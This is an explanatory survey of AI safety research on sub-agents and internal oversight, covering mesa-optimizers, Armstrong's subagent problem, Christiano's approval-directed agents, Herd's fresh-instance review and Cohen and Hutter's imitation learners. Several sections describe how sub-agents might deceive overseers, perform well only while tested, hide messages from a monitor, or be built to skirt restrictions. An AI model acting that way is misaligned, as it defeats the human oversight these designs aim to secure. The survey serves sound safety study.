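# Whether sufficiently capable agents need internal oversight of their own sub-agents

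## What sub-agents and internal oversight are

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal or standard. Capable agents pass tasks to other agents, run searches, rely on parts that training produced, and predict what other agents will do. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent launches, builds, contains or simulates, and it may pursue something that nobody asked the first agent to pursue. Suppose a construction firm asks an agent to design a bridge, and the agent tells a helper to buy steel at the lowest price. The helper picks a supplier that forges its test certificates. AI safety researchers disagree about what should catch such failures, and about whether that check should be inside the agent.

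On one view, an agent capable enough to work out its own methods will create helpers and inner parts that no outside observer can follow one by one, so it must have built-in ways to judge its own actions, reasoning steps and sub-agents. This concern comes partly from the study of embedded agents, which are made of parts and exist within the world they act on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) warn that such an agent faces threats from within as well as from its surroundings. It may start other optimizers as subroutines, on purpose or by accident, and these can cause trouble if they become powerful and their goals differ from its own.

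The alternative to internal oversight is to restrict what an agent can do, pursue or compute, and then show formally that the restricted agent never runs or creates an unrestricted one. A leading candidate is the imitation learner, a system that learns to predict and reproduce what a human demonstrator would do. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replies to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. Cohen and Hutter point out that most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator hijacking its behaviour. The dispute over restricted agents is therefore also largely about sub-agents.

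### Four kinds of sub-agent

A launched helper is a separate agent that another agent starts for a task and whose results the launching agent then uses. A clear example is the system in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which writes computer-checkable proofs. Its orchestrator, the language-model agent that launches the others, opens a separate session for each task. The helper cannot see the orchestrator's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes and files the orchestrator supplies.

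Sub-agents are now common in software work. Willison explains in *Subagents* that a coding agent delegates by starting a fresh copy of itself with a new prompt and a new context window, the text that a language model can process at once. In one of his sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompted a sub-agent to search the files and received a summary with what it needed to start editing. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for such work, sub-agents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives a default limit of twenty sub-agents at once and nesting three layers deep, with scripted workflows for users who need dozens or hundreds. The main tests in *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allowed at most four agents and did not let sub-agents create their own.

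A deliberately designed part is a component with a narrower goal that the designers, or the agent itself, chose for it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a house-building agent with a subsystem for stairs. The subsystem should build stairs only as a house requires them, but it cannot keep the agent's whole goal in view, because its purpose is to make the problem smaller. They think such parts may be manageable as long as people design them entirely or the agent sets its subgoals explicitly.

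Training can produce an optimizer that nobody designed. It searches a very large space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to reach an objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the outer search the base optimizer and its product a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer has to score well only on the cases that training checks, and it has to simplify the problem somehow, so its objective will tend to resemble a good rule of thumb. For example, a base optimizer that aims at making pizza might produce a mesa-optimizer that aims at kneading dough. Their example from nature is evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced intelligent animals that want many other things. Cohen and Hutter use "subagent" for something closely related, a goal-directed part inside a predictor that decides which thoughts are worth thinking.

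A simulated agent exists only because another system computes its behaviour to predict it. To forecast a chess player's move, a predictor may have to work out much of what the player would work out, and people disagree about whether that amounts to running an agent. One of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer goes further, involving intelligent beings who exist only in a predictor's models of the world and try to steer its output.

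All four can appear in a single job. Suppose the construction firm's agent launches a helper to price steel. It runs a search, written by the firm's engineers, that scores bridge layouts by the weight of their steel. Training on past projects has given the agent an internal planner that schedules the work. To help the firm win a tender, the agent models a rival bidder, computing what the rival would charge and why. The helper may choose the forger. The layout search may return a light deck that sways in the wind, because it scores only the weight of steel. The planner may push inspections to the end of the schedule if they only ever caused delays in training. The model of the rival may include a workable scheme for bribing the official who awards the contract, which the firm's own agent would then hold.

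An engineer could read the helper's instructions and the layout search's scoring rule, but nobody wrote down the planner's objective, and the firm may not know that its agent contains a planner. The simulated bidder lasts only as long as the forecast takes. These kinds can also overlap. If the engineers let their search cover programs as well as drawings, it could produce a learned optimizer.

### Why a definition is hard

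The firm might try to avoid all this by forbidding sub-agents, but it would then have to define them, which Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI control, considers almost impossible. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), he asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a person the AI has seduced is a sub-agent. A thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages might count as one sub-agent or as none. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. He adds that a virulent meme might turn the whole human population into sub-agents.

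Armstrong's best attempt defines sub-agents as "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". A meteor on course for Earth, for example, should have a large influence on the future, but its influence will be small if a reactive intelligence is there to divert it. An observer could thus detect agents by noticing when large random disturbances don't have their usual effects. Armstrong himself rejects the proposal, because an AI under such a rule would program its helpers not to react in the way the rule defines.

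In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) draws the general lesson that an imperfect definition gives an AI an incentive to build a sub-agent that skirts it. For example, suppose a rule forbids an AI from leaving behind anything that would have much influence if the AI itself stopped. The AI then has a reason to create powerful sub-agents that would carefully reverse their past influence if the AI were destroyed.

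Armstrong also tries a graded measure instead of a sharp boundary. Clippy, an imaginary AI, wants to own a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy is about to fall asleep and can only program a robot to go in its place. A few seconds after it falls asleep, an announcement will identify the right door. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while one that listens to the announcement and acts on it always succeeds, so the success rate indicates how much information the robot processes. Adding a human guard at the doors extends the scale. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking for him, one with a cannon has to find him first, and one with neither has to persuade him. Armstrong would calibrate the top of the scale by letting Clippy control the robot fully, but he expected the measure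 to fail without some further idea.

Jan Kulveit, who works on agents that consist of other agents, uses a looser, informal test. He asks whether it makes sense to model a collective as an agent. He borrows the criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a thing as an agent if ascribing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict what it does. Kulveit does not claim that this settles the matter, and he thinks AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents within agents. One commenter on his proposal replied that a composite of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind and probably of the first general AI systems as well. The test is good enough for sorting examples, but it has the same weakness as a rule for a capable agent that Armstrong found in his own attempts, because the agent could build helpers that nobody finds it useful to describe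 in terms of beliefs and goals.

This difficulty is a bigger problem for a ban on sub-agents than for a check, because a ban fails wherever its definition fails. An overseer who judges actions can object to buying forged steel without first deciding whether the helper was an agent, as long as the overseer learns of the purchase.

### Oversight and restriction

Internal oversight consists of checks within an agent that judge its actions, reasoning steps and sub-agents. External oversight consists of checks by people or systems outside the agent. In both cases, the overseer is the person or process whose judgement of an action counts. For example, the bridge-designing agent exercises internal oversight if it compares every steel quote with a register of certified mills before accepting the helper's answer, while a staff engineer who signs off each order provides external oversight.

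*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system with a simple form of internal oversight. A sub-agent that needs an adjustment pauses and returns control to the orchestrator, which can revise the task and resume the same sub-agent, replace it, or terminate it. This oversight is meant to get the task finished. Judging whether a sub-agent's methods are acceptable would require a different standard.

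Whether oversight is internal or external depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. The orchestrator is an outside overseer from the steel-pricing helper's position, but the construction firm sees the orchestrator and its helpers as one agent checking itself.

A restricted agent is one whose design limits what it can do, pursue or compute, while an unrestricted agent pursues goals in the world without those limits. For example, a short list of permitted tools limits what an agent can do, training it purely to match a demonstrator is meant to limit what it pursues, and a cap on processor time limits what it can compute. Armstrong doubts that such limits carry over to the things a restricted agent builds. A restricted agent can still be very capable, and Cohen and Hutter have highly advanced imitators in mind.

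A single design can also combine restriction and oversight. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that is designed to underestimate the probability of each available action and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability. The imitator's uncertainty determines when an outside overseer steps in. In ordinary engineering, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends a sub-agent with a fresh context when a user wants independent judgement, and advises making a reviewer read-only. Such a reviewer is a restricted agent that carries out internal oversight, so restriction and oversight are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

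"Internal oversight" is a description, and no established technical term matches it exactly. Demski and Garrabrant write about subsystem alignment, Armstrong about the subagent problem, and Kulveit about hierarchical agency. In work on approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect an overseer to rate highest, "internal approval-direction" means choosing the steps of the agent's own reasoning in the same way. These terms overlap but differ in scope. Subsystem alignment includes optimizers that arise by accident during a search, whereas Armstrong is mostly concerned with helpers that a capable AI would create on purpose.

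### Three meanings of "need"

The claim that sufficiently capable agents need internal oversight can mean any of the following:

1. Internal oversight is unavoidable for capability. No agent becomes highly capable without judging its own steps and its helpers.
2. Internal oversight is required for safety. A highly capable agent without it would be unsafe, whatever other precautions its designers took.
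3. Internal oversight is enough for safety. A highly capable agent that has it needs no checks from outside.

The capability claim is somewhat plausible for any agent that delegates, since an agent that cannot tell a sound steel quote from a bad one gains little from a helper. But some work doesn't require delegation. Yuan and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to compare a single agent with several ways of dividing tasks among helpers. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks, the single agent solved 76.7 per cent, while three existing multi-agent methods solved between 67.5 and 71.5 per cent. On AgentIF-OneDay, a set of everyday assistant tasks, their own delegation method scored 71.8 and the single agent scored 53.6. They suggest that helpers improve results when a task splits into nearly independent parts and worsen them when its steps depend closely on each other.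 On this evidence, a designer could forbid launched helpers for some tasks without losing performance, but this would not address learned optimizers or simulated agents. Even if the capability claim is true, internal oversight may not make an agent safe, because the checks that make the agent effective may measure success only by its own goal.

The two answers disagree about whether safety requires internal oversight. A single design that is highly capable and safe without internal oversight would refute that requirement, and the imitation learner is a candidate. Someone who defends the requirement has to show that an imitation learner would contain or create a dangerous sub-agent, or that it could never become highly capable. Cohen and Hutter argue only that advanced imitators would likely not cause human extinction, which is a much weaker claim than that they would be safe in general.

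The most far-reaching claim is that internal oversight is enough. According to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on AI agents, human oversight will always be necessary, because failure is a normal part of turning goals into plans and plans into actions. If that is right, internal oversight is not enough, but it may still be required, since an agent can need both internal and external checks. An internal overseer may also apply the wrong standard. If the construction firm's agent judges its helpers by cost alone, it can examine each of them carefully and still buy the forged steel.

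## The case for building oversight into the agent

The oldest argument that a complex mind must supervise itself comes from cognitive science and is about competence rather than safety. A mind with many motives and limited time cannot act on all of them, or even think about all of them, so it needs a way to decide what to think about.

### Managing a mind with limited resources

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, begin by observing that people have many independent motives, which do not all derive from one top-level goal. People also cannot assess or plan for many motives at once, and thinking about one goal takes time that a more urgent action may need. Beaudoin and Sloman conclude that people must schedule their own deliberation by deciding which goals to assess and plan for, and in what order.

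To study this, Beaudoin and Sloman designed a simulated nursery. The babies are robots that can fall into ditches, run out of battery or start hitting each other when an area gets too crowded. Robot nannies with very limited intelligence carry them around and signal to a nursemaid, a cleverer machine outside the nursery, when they detect a problem. The nursemaid cannot respond to every signal, so Beaudoin and Sloman assume a filter based on "insistence", a quick and fallible estimate of how important and urgent a goal is. The filter keeps minor problems from interrupting work on a serious one. Beaudoin and Sloman set out to model one agent, and they treat the nannies as part of the nursemaid's perceptual and motor systems, even though the arrangement looks like an orchestrator with helpers.

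This kind of self-control is generally called meta-management. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, credits the term to Beaudoin's 1994 work and uses it for the ways a system monitors, evaluates and redirects its own processing. He argues for meta-management on engineering grounds. A single control mechanism that handles every circumstance becomes very complex, and it is often simpler to add a second mechanism to monitor and adjust the first. For instance, an animal may have an alarm that makes it freeze or flee. The alarm has to be fast, so it relies on crude pattern matching and sometimes goes off needlessly. Another mechanism must then control when the alarm can interrupt.

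Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, describes a very simple version of internal oversight in *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He divides a brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which senses and acts only on the A-brain. The B-brain might learn to stop the A-brain when it keeps repeating itself, or make it take a broader view when it is lost in detail. Minsky compares the B-brain to a management consultant, who can assess a client's methods without understanding all the details of the client's profession. But if the A-brain is adding up a long column of numbers, the B-brain may mistake the work for a pointless loop and interfere.

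A C-brain could watch the B-brain, and so on, though Sloman expects practical limits on the number of layers. He describes an alternative that his colleague Catriona Kennedy built to protect software from intruders, in which several monitors watch the main system and one another. Each can restore the original code of a module that starts to behave abnormally, so an intruder has to disable all the monitors at once. This repair requires a correct copy of the module, which would not exist for a part that had the wrong objective from the start.

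This tradition supports the claim that capability requires internal oversight, at least for agents that resemble people, but it gives much less support to the claim about safety. The B-brain can be useful without information about the A-brain's goals, but without that information it would detect no problem with an A-brain that was efficiently buying forged steel. The capability claim also has limits. Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, lists monitoring and evaluating internal processes among the things such an agent does, but he warns against assuming that all intelligent agents have the same capabilities. An agent with a single top-level goal would have less to manage, although Beaudoin and Sloman point out that its subgoals would still interact.

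Self-observation is also partial and fallible. Minsky concedes in *Reflective Thinking* that a system could never practically see all its own details at once. Sloman treats introspection as a kind of perception, which can be mistaken like any other.

In his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) warns that the more freedom people give their servants to choose methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents, and that they may discover too late that the servants misread their goals. He was writing about people who delegate to programs, but his warning applies equally to an agent that delegates to its own parts.

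### Parts that work at cross purposes

Demski and Garrabrant develop this concern as the problem of subsystem alignment. An agent that cannot yet solve a problem has to break it into smaller computations. Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why the parts that carry out these computations may work against each other or the whole agent: subgoals, pointers and search.

Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to complete it. Suppose an agent that aims to save the world needs money, and starts a sub-agent that aims only to make money. The sub-agent may suggest a plan that looks like an ordinary way to get rich but would destroy the world to make even more. In a milder case, a house-building agent has a sub-agent that aims only to build stairs. That sub-agent has no reason to stop when the house has enough stairs, so its subgoal has to refer back to the main goal.

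Such a reference to the agent's goal, called a pointer, is hard to build. An agent building a house could give its stair-builder the full goal of building a good house, but it would then contain a second house-builder, and dividing the work would have achieved nothing. If it gives the stair-builder a smaller goal, it has to judge success by a substitute, such as whether the rest of the agent accepts the stairs. A stair-builder that optimizes for acceptance may find it easier to persuade the rest of the agent than to build good stairs. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to ask a subsystem to do a task, rather than to convince the wider system that it is doing it, without passing on the entire goal.

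When an agent can't divide a problem any further, it must search for a solution by trial and error. This search can produce a learned optimizer, whose objective may be wrong even if the designer gave the search the right one. One response is to limit what the search looks for, for example to designs for stairs rather than agents that try to build stairs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this would work for a powerful search, because an optimizer it found would benefit from acting as an agent, whatever its objective.

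Testing from outside may not reveal the difference, because an optimizer that worked out how the search selects solutions could perform well purely to survive, then change its behaviour once testing ended. Demski and Garrabrant show how hard this is to rule out with a simplified problem. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, a single 0 would be catastrophic, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before they print 0. Let BB(L) be the most 1s that any program of length L prints before its first 0, counting only programs that eventually print 0. To be completely sure of a random program of that length, a tester would have to watch it print BB(L) ones.

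BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. The tester's average wait across programs of length L also grows faster than any computable function, because even if all but the worst program were easy cases, the average would be about BB(L) divided by an exponential function of L. The argument assumes code that nobody can read at all, which is too pessimistic about most real software. But it explains why someone worried about sub-agents would want to examine their reasoning as well as their results.

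A natural remedy is to have one part of the agent watch the others, but the overseer is itself a part. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a deliberately crude design. One subsystem forms beliefs and aims only to make them accurate, while a second chooses actions and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may find a way to deceive the first and so appear to succeed.

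A design is robust to relative scale if it does not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks lack this property. One neural network produces, say, images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training can fail if either becomes too strong, because the weaker one no longer gets a useful signal. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish robustness to relative scale from robustness to scaling up and to scaling down. A system is robust to scaling up if it still behaves well as it gets better at optimizing, and robust to scaling down if it fails safely when weaker than its designers expected.

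Demski and Garrabrant advise that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless there is a strong explanation of why it always can. This advice also counts against a simple kind of internal oversight, in which an orchestrator can catch a helper's tricks only because it runs on a better model. That protection disappears when a firm upgrades the helpers. Demski and Garrabrant do not prescribe an internal overseer, and their stated aim is a unified agent whose parts have no conflict to police.

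### Arthur and Hugh

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the approval-directed agent. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human overseer called Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing a goal in the usual sense.

Arthur chooses the actions Hugh would approve of, rather than actions whose consequences Hugh would like. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the moves that win. The quality of Arthur's decisions is therefore limited by the ability of the weaker of the two. Christiano proposes starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together. For example, Hugh might approve of a change that gave Arthur a better-informed overseer.

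Christiano expects the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does a careless job, and someone will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake from its users, since they would correct it. Arthur also switches off if Hugh would rate that action most highly, even if Arthur estimates that it could do more good by continuing.

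Arthur's choice can depend on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will collapse. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead rate actions by how much is at stake. If he gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal crossing and 0.999 to an unnecessary detour, the detour has the higher expected rating, so Arthur takes it.

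### Approval for the steps in between

Arthur still has to predict Hugh, and may choose calculations because they will improve the prediction. The part of Arthur that makes these choices is a sub-agent with a goal, even though the agent as a whole was supposed to have none. Christiano proposes applying the same rule within the agent, so that Arthur performs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly.

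He thinks this could work better than maximizing Hugh's approval of the final action. Hugh may rate some bad actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find those actions. Hugh would not approve of a search for ways to fool him, so an agent that needs his approval for each step would not do this. In the construction firm, an agent that only wanted the staff engineer's signature might rank suppliers by how convincing their certificates look. The engineer would object to that ranking if he had to approve it as a step, even if he could not spot a forgery.

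An obvious objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. To decide whether Hugh would approve of a step, Arthur has to take further steps, each of which would need its own decision. For example, a computer cannot check whether Hugh would approve every time it moves data between registers, the small stores inside its processor, because checking would itself require moving data between registers.

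Christiano accepts that approval stops making sense at this level, but replies that goals do too. A chess program moves data because that is its next instruction, not because it believes this will help it win. A programmer chose the instruction because it seemed likely to help. Similarly, an approval-directed agent can follow instructions and simple heuristics without reasoning about Hugh, as long as Hugh would approve of how the agent came to have them. Oversight applies when someone chooses or revises a heuristic, but can be absent while the agent uses it.

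This answers the regress, but the whole scheme then depends on where the heuristics come from. Christiano gives a small example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization, and the rule performed poorly. He could have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice, with the option of asking him when it was unsure. Such a part would be approval-directed and easy to build. He concedes, though, that there is much more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of.

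He also concedes that some ways of building AI probably cannot produce approval-directed agents. His example is a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and selects those that behave intelligently, which would give its designers very crude control over how the selected agent used its intelligence. He thought people were unlikely to build a whole agent this way, but more likely to use a similar search for its components. Training a large neural network is closer to that kind of search than to choosing heuristics one at a time, so his reply to the regress helps least with learned optimizers.

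Christiano adds that an agent made of approval-directed parts differs from an approval-directed agent. Hugh may approve of every step and still find the resulting decision too subtle to follow. Christiano considers this an advantage because it lets the agent exceed Hugh's ability. But the safety of the final decision then depends on the assumption that good steps add up to a good result.

### What an overseer has to know

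Christiano believes that judging an action requires knowing everything the agent knows, and nothing more. Suppose an agent, Arthur, must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. His overseer, Hugh, only needs to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given Arthur's evidence and at least as much time to think. He doesn't need to find out where it actually is. This is much easier than evaluating every consequence of an action, but it can be difficult even for an overseer who is smarter than the agent.

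Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the difficulty formally, using a strong agent B that oversees a weaker agent A. A produces an output y, whose true value is U(y), and B gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) estimates U(y) well enough that A cannot predict the errors, A gets the highest expected reward by doing what is truly best. But A may have thoughts while producing y that B never has, and A may learn from them where B's estimate is wrong.

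One example is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. B wants A to fill in part of the grid in a way that can be completed. A finds a complete solution and shows only part of it. B is the better solver, but most of the solutions it finds will not match A's part, so B cannot tell whether that part can be completed. In another example, B wants A to make pictures of cats without hidden messages. B cannot detect a well-hidden message, so it has to give all the pictures the same score, and A gains nothing by leaving messages out.

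A comment on the Arbital page points out an important difference between the Sudoku and cat picture cases. A can justify its Sudoku answer by revealing the rest of the grid, and B can reward it for doing so. There is no short proof that the cat picture is good, though there may be a proof that it is bad. The overseer therefore needs a way to elicit arguments against the output, which A may have no reason to volunteer. Checking a steel supplier is more like checking the cat picture, because a phone call to the mill might expose a forged certificate, but no number of certificates can prove that they are all genuine.

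One attempted solution is to let B see A's thought processes as well as its output, so that B has all of A's information. That access is probably the best argument for placing oversight inside the agent. A staff engineer who receives an order for steel sees only a supplier and a price, but a check with access to the helper's work might reveal that the helper had discarded every supplier whose certificates were easy to verify. But access is useful only if the overseer can interpret what it sees, so the Arbital page calls for a solution that assumes less about how A's mind works. The helper's notes are in English, while the firm's learned planner consists of numbers, which are harder to interpret.

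### Review by a fresh instance

Language-model agents do much of their planning in ordinary language, which makes their plans easier to review. Seth Herd proposes a way to do this in *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, written when the best-known such agent was AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model to plan and act. In his design, the agent submits its plans to a fresh instance of a language model that has seen none of the conversation behind them. The reviewer receives a description of the plan and the agent's goals, including written safety goals such as checking with the user before doing anything dangerous.

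The simplest review is an estimate of how likely the plan is to fulfil the goals. In a fuller version, one instance first describes how the plan could fail and what its worst side effects might be. A new instance then estimates how likely each outcome is, in answer to several wordings of the question, and ordinary code averages the estimates. The agent uses the results to revise its plan, or asks a human if the possible consequences are severe and likely enough. A reviewer of the steel order might raise the risk of forged certificates even if the helper had never mentioned it.

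Herd compares the reviewer to a new person examining a committee's plan. An instance that produced a harmful plan would have to outsmart a system of other instances. However, the reviewers' independence is limited. The description of the plan may carry over its author's bias or contain text that manipulates the reviewer, and copies of one model may share its blind spots. Herd suggests using different models as well as fresh copies to make collusion harder.

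Herd expects the review to have a low alignment tax, meaning that it would add little overhead or even improve performance. Developers will want to check whether plans are likely to work, and they can use the same procedure to check whether plans are likely to do harm. Herd guesses that an agent approaching human ability would produce hundreds to millions of prompts and responses while developing a useful plan. People could not read them all, so he envisages a separate AI system to help with outside review. He still expects developers to resist a review that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans.

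More elaborate prompting can improve a reviewer. Herd cites Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model generate and evaluate several lines of reasoning. It raised GPT-4's success rate on the game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from 4 to 74 per cent. But the same methods also improve the planner, so they do not guarantee that the reviewer keeps up with it. Models also do not always follow the reasoning they write down, so a reviewer may approve an explanation that had little to do with the plan. And checking a plan against the agent's goals offers no protection if the reviewer and the planner both interpret those goals differently from the people who wrote them.

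Herd concludes that internal review is not reliable enough to be an agent's only safeguard, and he would combine it with external review and with training that makes harmful plans less likely. He presents it as an extra layer of protection with low enough overhead for people to adopt, and does not claim that it is indispensable. Its value depends on how reliably models judge harmful plans, which has to be measured.

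### Whether the parts are agents

If an agent's parts are not agents themselves, talk of conflict and deception among them may be misleading. The commenter who rejected Kulveit's picture of one mind as many agents adds that the picture is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. Kulveit thinks it can help people understand AI systems. He suggests that training can leave a model with parts that track different aims, such as being helpful and being harmless, and that the model's character develops as these parts interact.

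The objection does count against the more dramatic illustrations. Demski and Garrabrant say that their design, in which one subsystem may deceive the other, is not particularly realistic. But the objection has little force against launched helpers, which are separate agents on almost any definition, and Herd's proposal needs only those. Christiano's proposal does not depend on whether the parts are agents, because Hugh rates steps, and a step can be bad whether or not an agent took it. This is important because the firm's layout search has no beliefs or schemes and still returns a bridge deck that sways in the wind.

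The objection does weaken the inference from complexity to danger. If most of a capable agent's parts have no goals to pursue outside their narrow task, ordinary testing may find their faults, and the agent may not need anything as elaborate as internal approval. Demski and Garrabrant show only that training could produce goal-directed parts, and whether it tends to do so is an empirical question.

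### Whether the problem has only moved

A more damaging objection is that approval-direction hides the alignment problem inside the agent. Someone still has to build the part that finds highly rated actions, and that part may contain misaligned optimizers. Someone also has to define Hugh's considered judgement, which may be as hard as defining a good goal.

Christiano agrees that these problems remain and that both kinds of agent face them, but he denies that a flawed notion of goals within the agent would do much damage. The agent's actions still have to earn Hugh's approval, and the agent can correct its design over time if Hugh wants it to. To do much damage, an internal error would have to cause irreversible harm while the agent was choosing a single action. The best counterexample he can think of is extortion. Someone might run many copies of the agent's memory-management unit in situations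 that reward forgetting, to induce the real unit to forget a critical fact. He does not consider this a serious threat.

His reply is convincing to the extent that Hugh can recognize a bad action. The Sudoku and cat-picture examples show that Hugh sometimes cannot, and in those cases his rating of the action does not protect against whatever happened inside the agent.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, reassessed the proposal in 2026 in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's plan for building such agents. An agent works with many copies of itself to solve problems it could not solve alone, a new agent learns to reproduce the results, and the cycle repeats. Byrnes thinks these methods would never produce a very powerful AI. The plan also raises the sub-agent problem itself. Demski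 and Garrabrant note that an agent with so many copies would have to divide up problems without creating harmful subcomputations, and could easily use the copies for the kind of brute-force search that produces them.

Byrnes still wants to keep the idea of approval. Following an earlier discussion by Demski, he compares it with a known solution to a simpler problem. An agent that maximizes the output of its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, has a reason to rewrite the formula to always give a high score. If the agent instead evaluates each plan with its current formula, the plan to rewrite it scores badly. Similarly, an agent that maximizes a human's future ratings has a reason to manipulate the human. If it instead evaluates plans by the human's current judgement, a plan to brainwash the human gets a low rating.

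Byrnes sees two obstacles. First, a capable agent might need billions or trillions of such evaluations, so a learned model of the human would have to make them, and nobody knows what would happen when the model and the human disagreed. The alignment problem would then recur in the model, much as the critics say. Second, the model might not be competent to make the evaluations. An agent inventing new technology might consider an experiment on "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (a phrase Byrnes made up), and a model of its present supervisor could not judge the idea because the supervisor would not know what the words meant.

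Byrnes does not claim to have solved either problem, but he believes human pride shows the basic mechanism at work. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he does not want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. The trick might well succeed in impressing the real Hugh, but the Hugh whom Alex imagines while considering the plan is appalled by it, so the plan seems bad to Alex. Byrnes hypothesizes that an innate reward in the human brain produces this effect. If so, a mind can be generally intelligent and still have something like an internal overseer that discourages it from manipulating its real overseer.

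Byrnes acknowledges that the analogy has a weakness. The imagined overseer only influences Alex's decision, and Alex may still deceive Hugh if other motives are strong enough. A commenter also asked how imagined approval could stay connected to what is actually good, since no feedback would correct it if the two diverged. Byrnes answered that his post contained no plan for aligning AI, and that he was still trying to find one or prove that none exists.

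## The case for restricted agents

Every form of internal oversight, from Christiano's overseer to Herd's fresh reviewer, relies on a judge that has to be right while the agent is running. The judge is also one more part that could go wrong. People who favour restriction would rather remove the need for a judge by designing the agent so that an unrestricted agent can never arise inside it.

Designers can also examine a restriction before the agent starts running and fix any gaps they find in the argument for it, whereas a judge that fails in use may allow something irreversible. Suppose the construction firm limits its steel-buying helper to mills that its engineers have inspected. Even a helper that ignored certificates could not buy from the forger. The firm still depends on the list being right, but it can check the list before the helper buys anything.

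A firm that restricts its agent to a list of suppliers gains assurance but gives up every good supplier that is not on the list. More ambitious restrictions also trade capability for assurance, and their guarantees are only as reliable as their assumptions.

### Imitating people

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument for the safety of imitation learners is that an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, and a good imitator is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from such a system needs to justify every step leading to it.

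The argument assumes that the imitation stays accurate in the situations that matter. An imitator could match people closely in ordinary situations and still fail in a rare one, and critics suggest that a hostile sub-agent inside it might cause such a failure on purpose. Small errors can also compound, because one mistake may lead to circumstances that the demonstrator never faced. Earlier theorists avoided this problem by assuming that the environment resets, which removes the effects of past mistakes.

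Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption in their work on online imitation. Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight, or initial degree of belief, for each. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It then considers a model only if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any model under consideration assigns to that action. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

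Suppose the firm's imitator has two serious models of its staff engineer. One gives a 90 per cent chance that he would reject a supplier, and the other gives 70 per cent. The imitator has a 70 per cent chance of rejecting the supplier, a 10 per cent chance of accepting it and a 20 per cent chance of asking the engineer. If either model gave no chance of his accepting, the imitator would never accept the supplier without asking him.

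Cohen and colleagues prove that queries become rarer over time. They also prove that the true model of the demonstrator always remains among the serious ones with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Their main safety result is about bad events. Let p be the probability that a bad event would happen within t steps if the demonstrator chose every action. When the imitator runs instead, the probability that the event happens and the true model always remains among the serious ones is at most

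t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³

Here x = t²s / (27p) and s = |A|(24/w + 12) / α³, where |A| is the number of available actions. As p shrinks, x grows and the bound falls towards zero. So an event that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, even though the imitator started with no knowledge of the demonstrator's habits.

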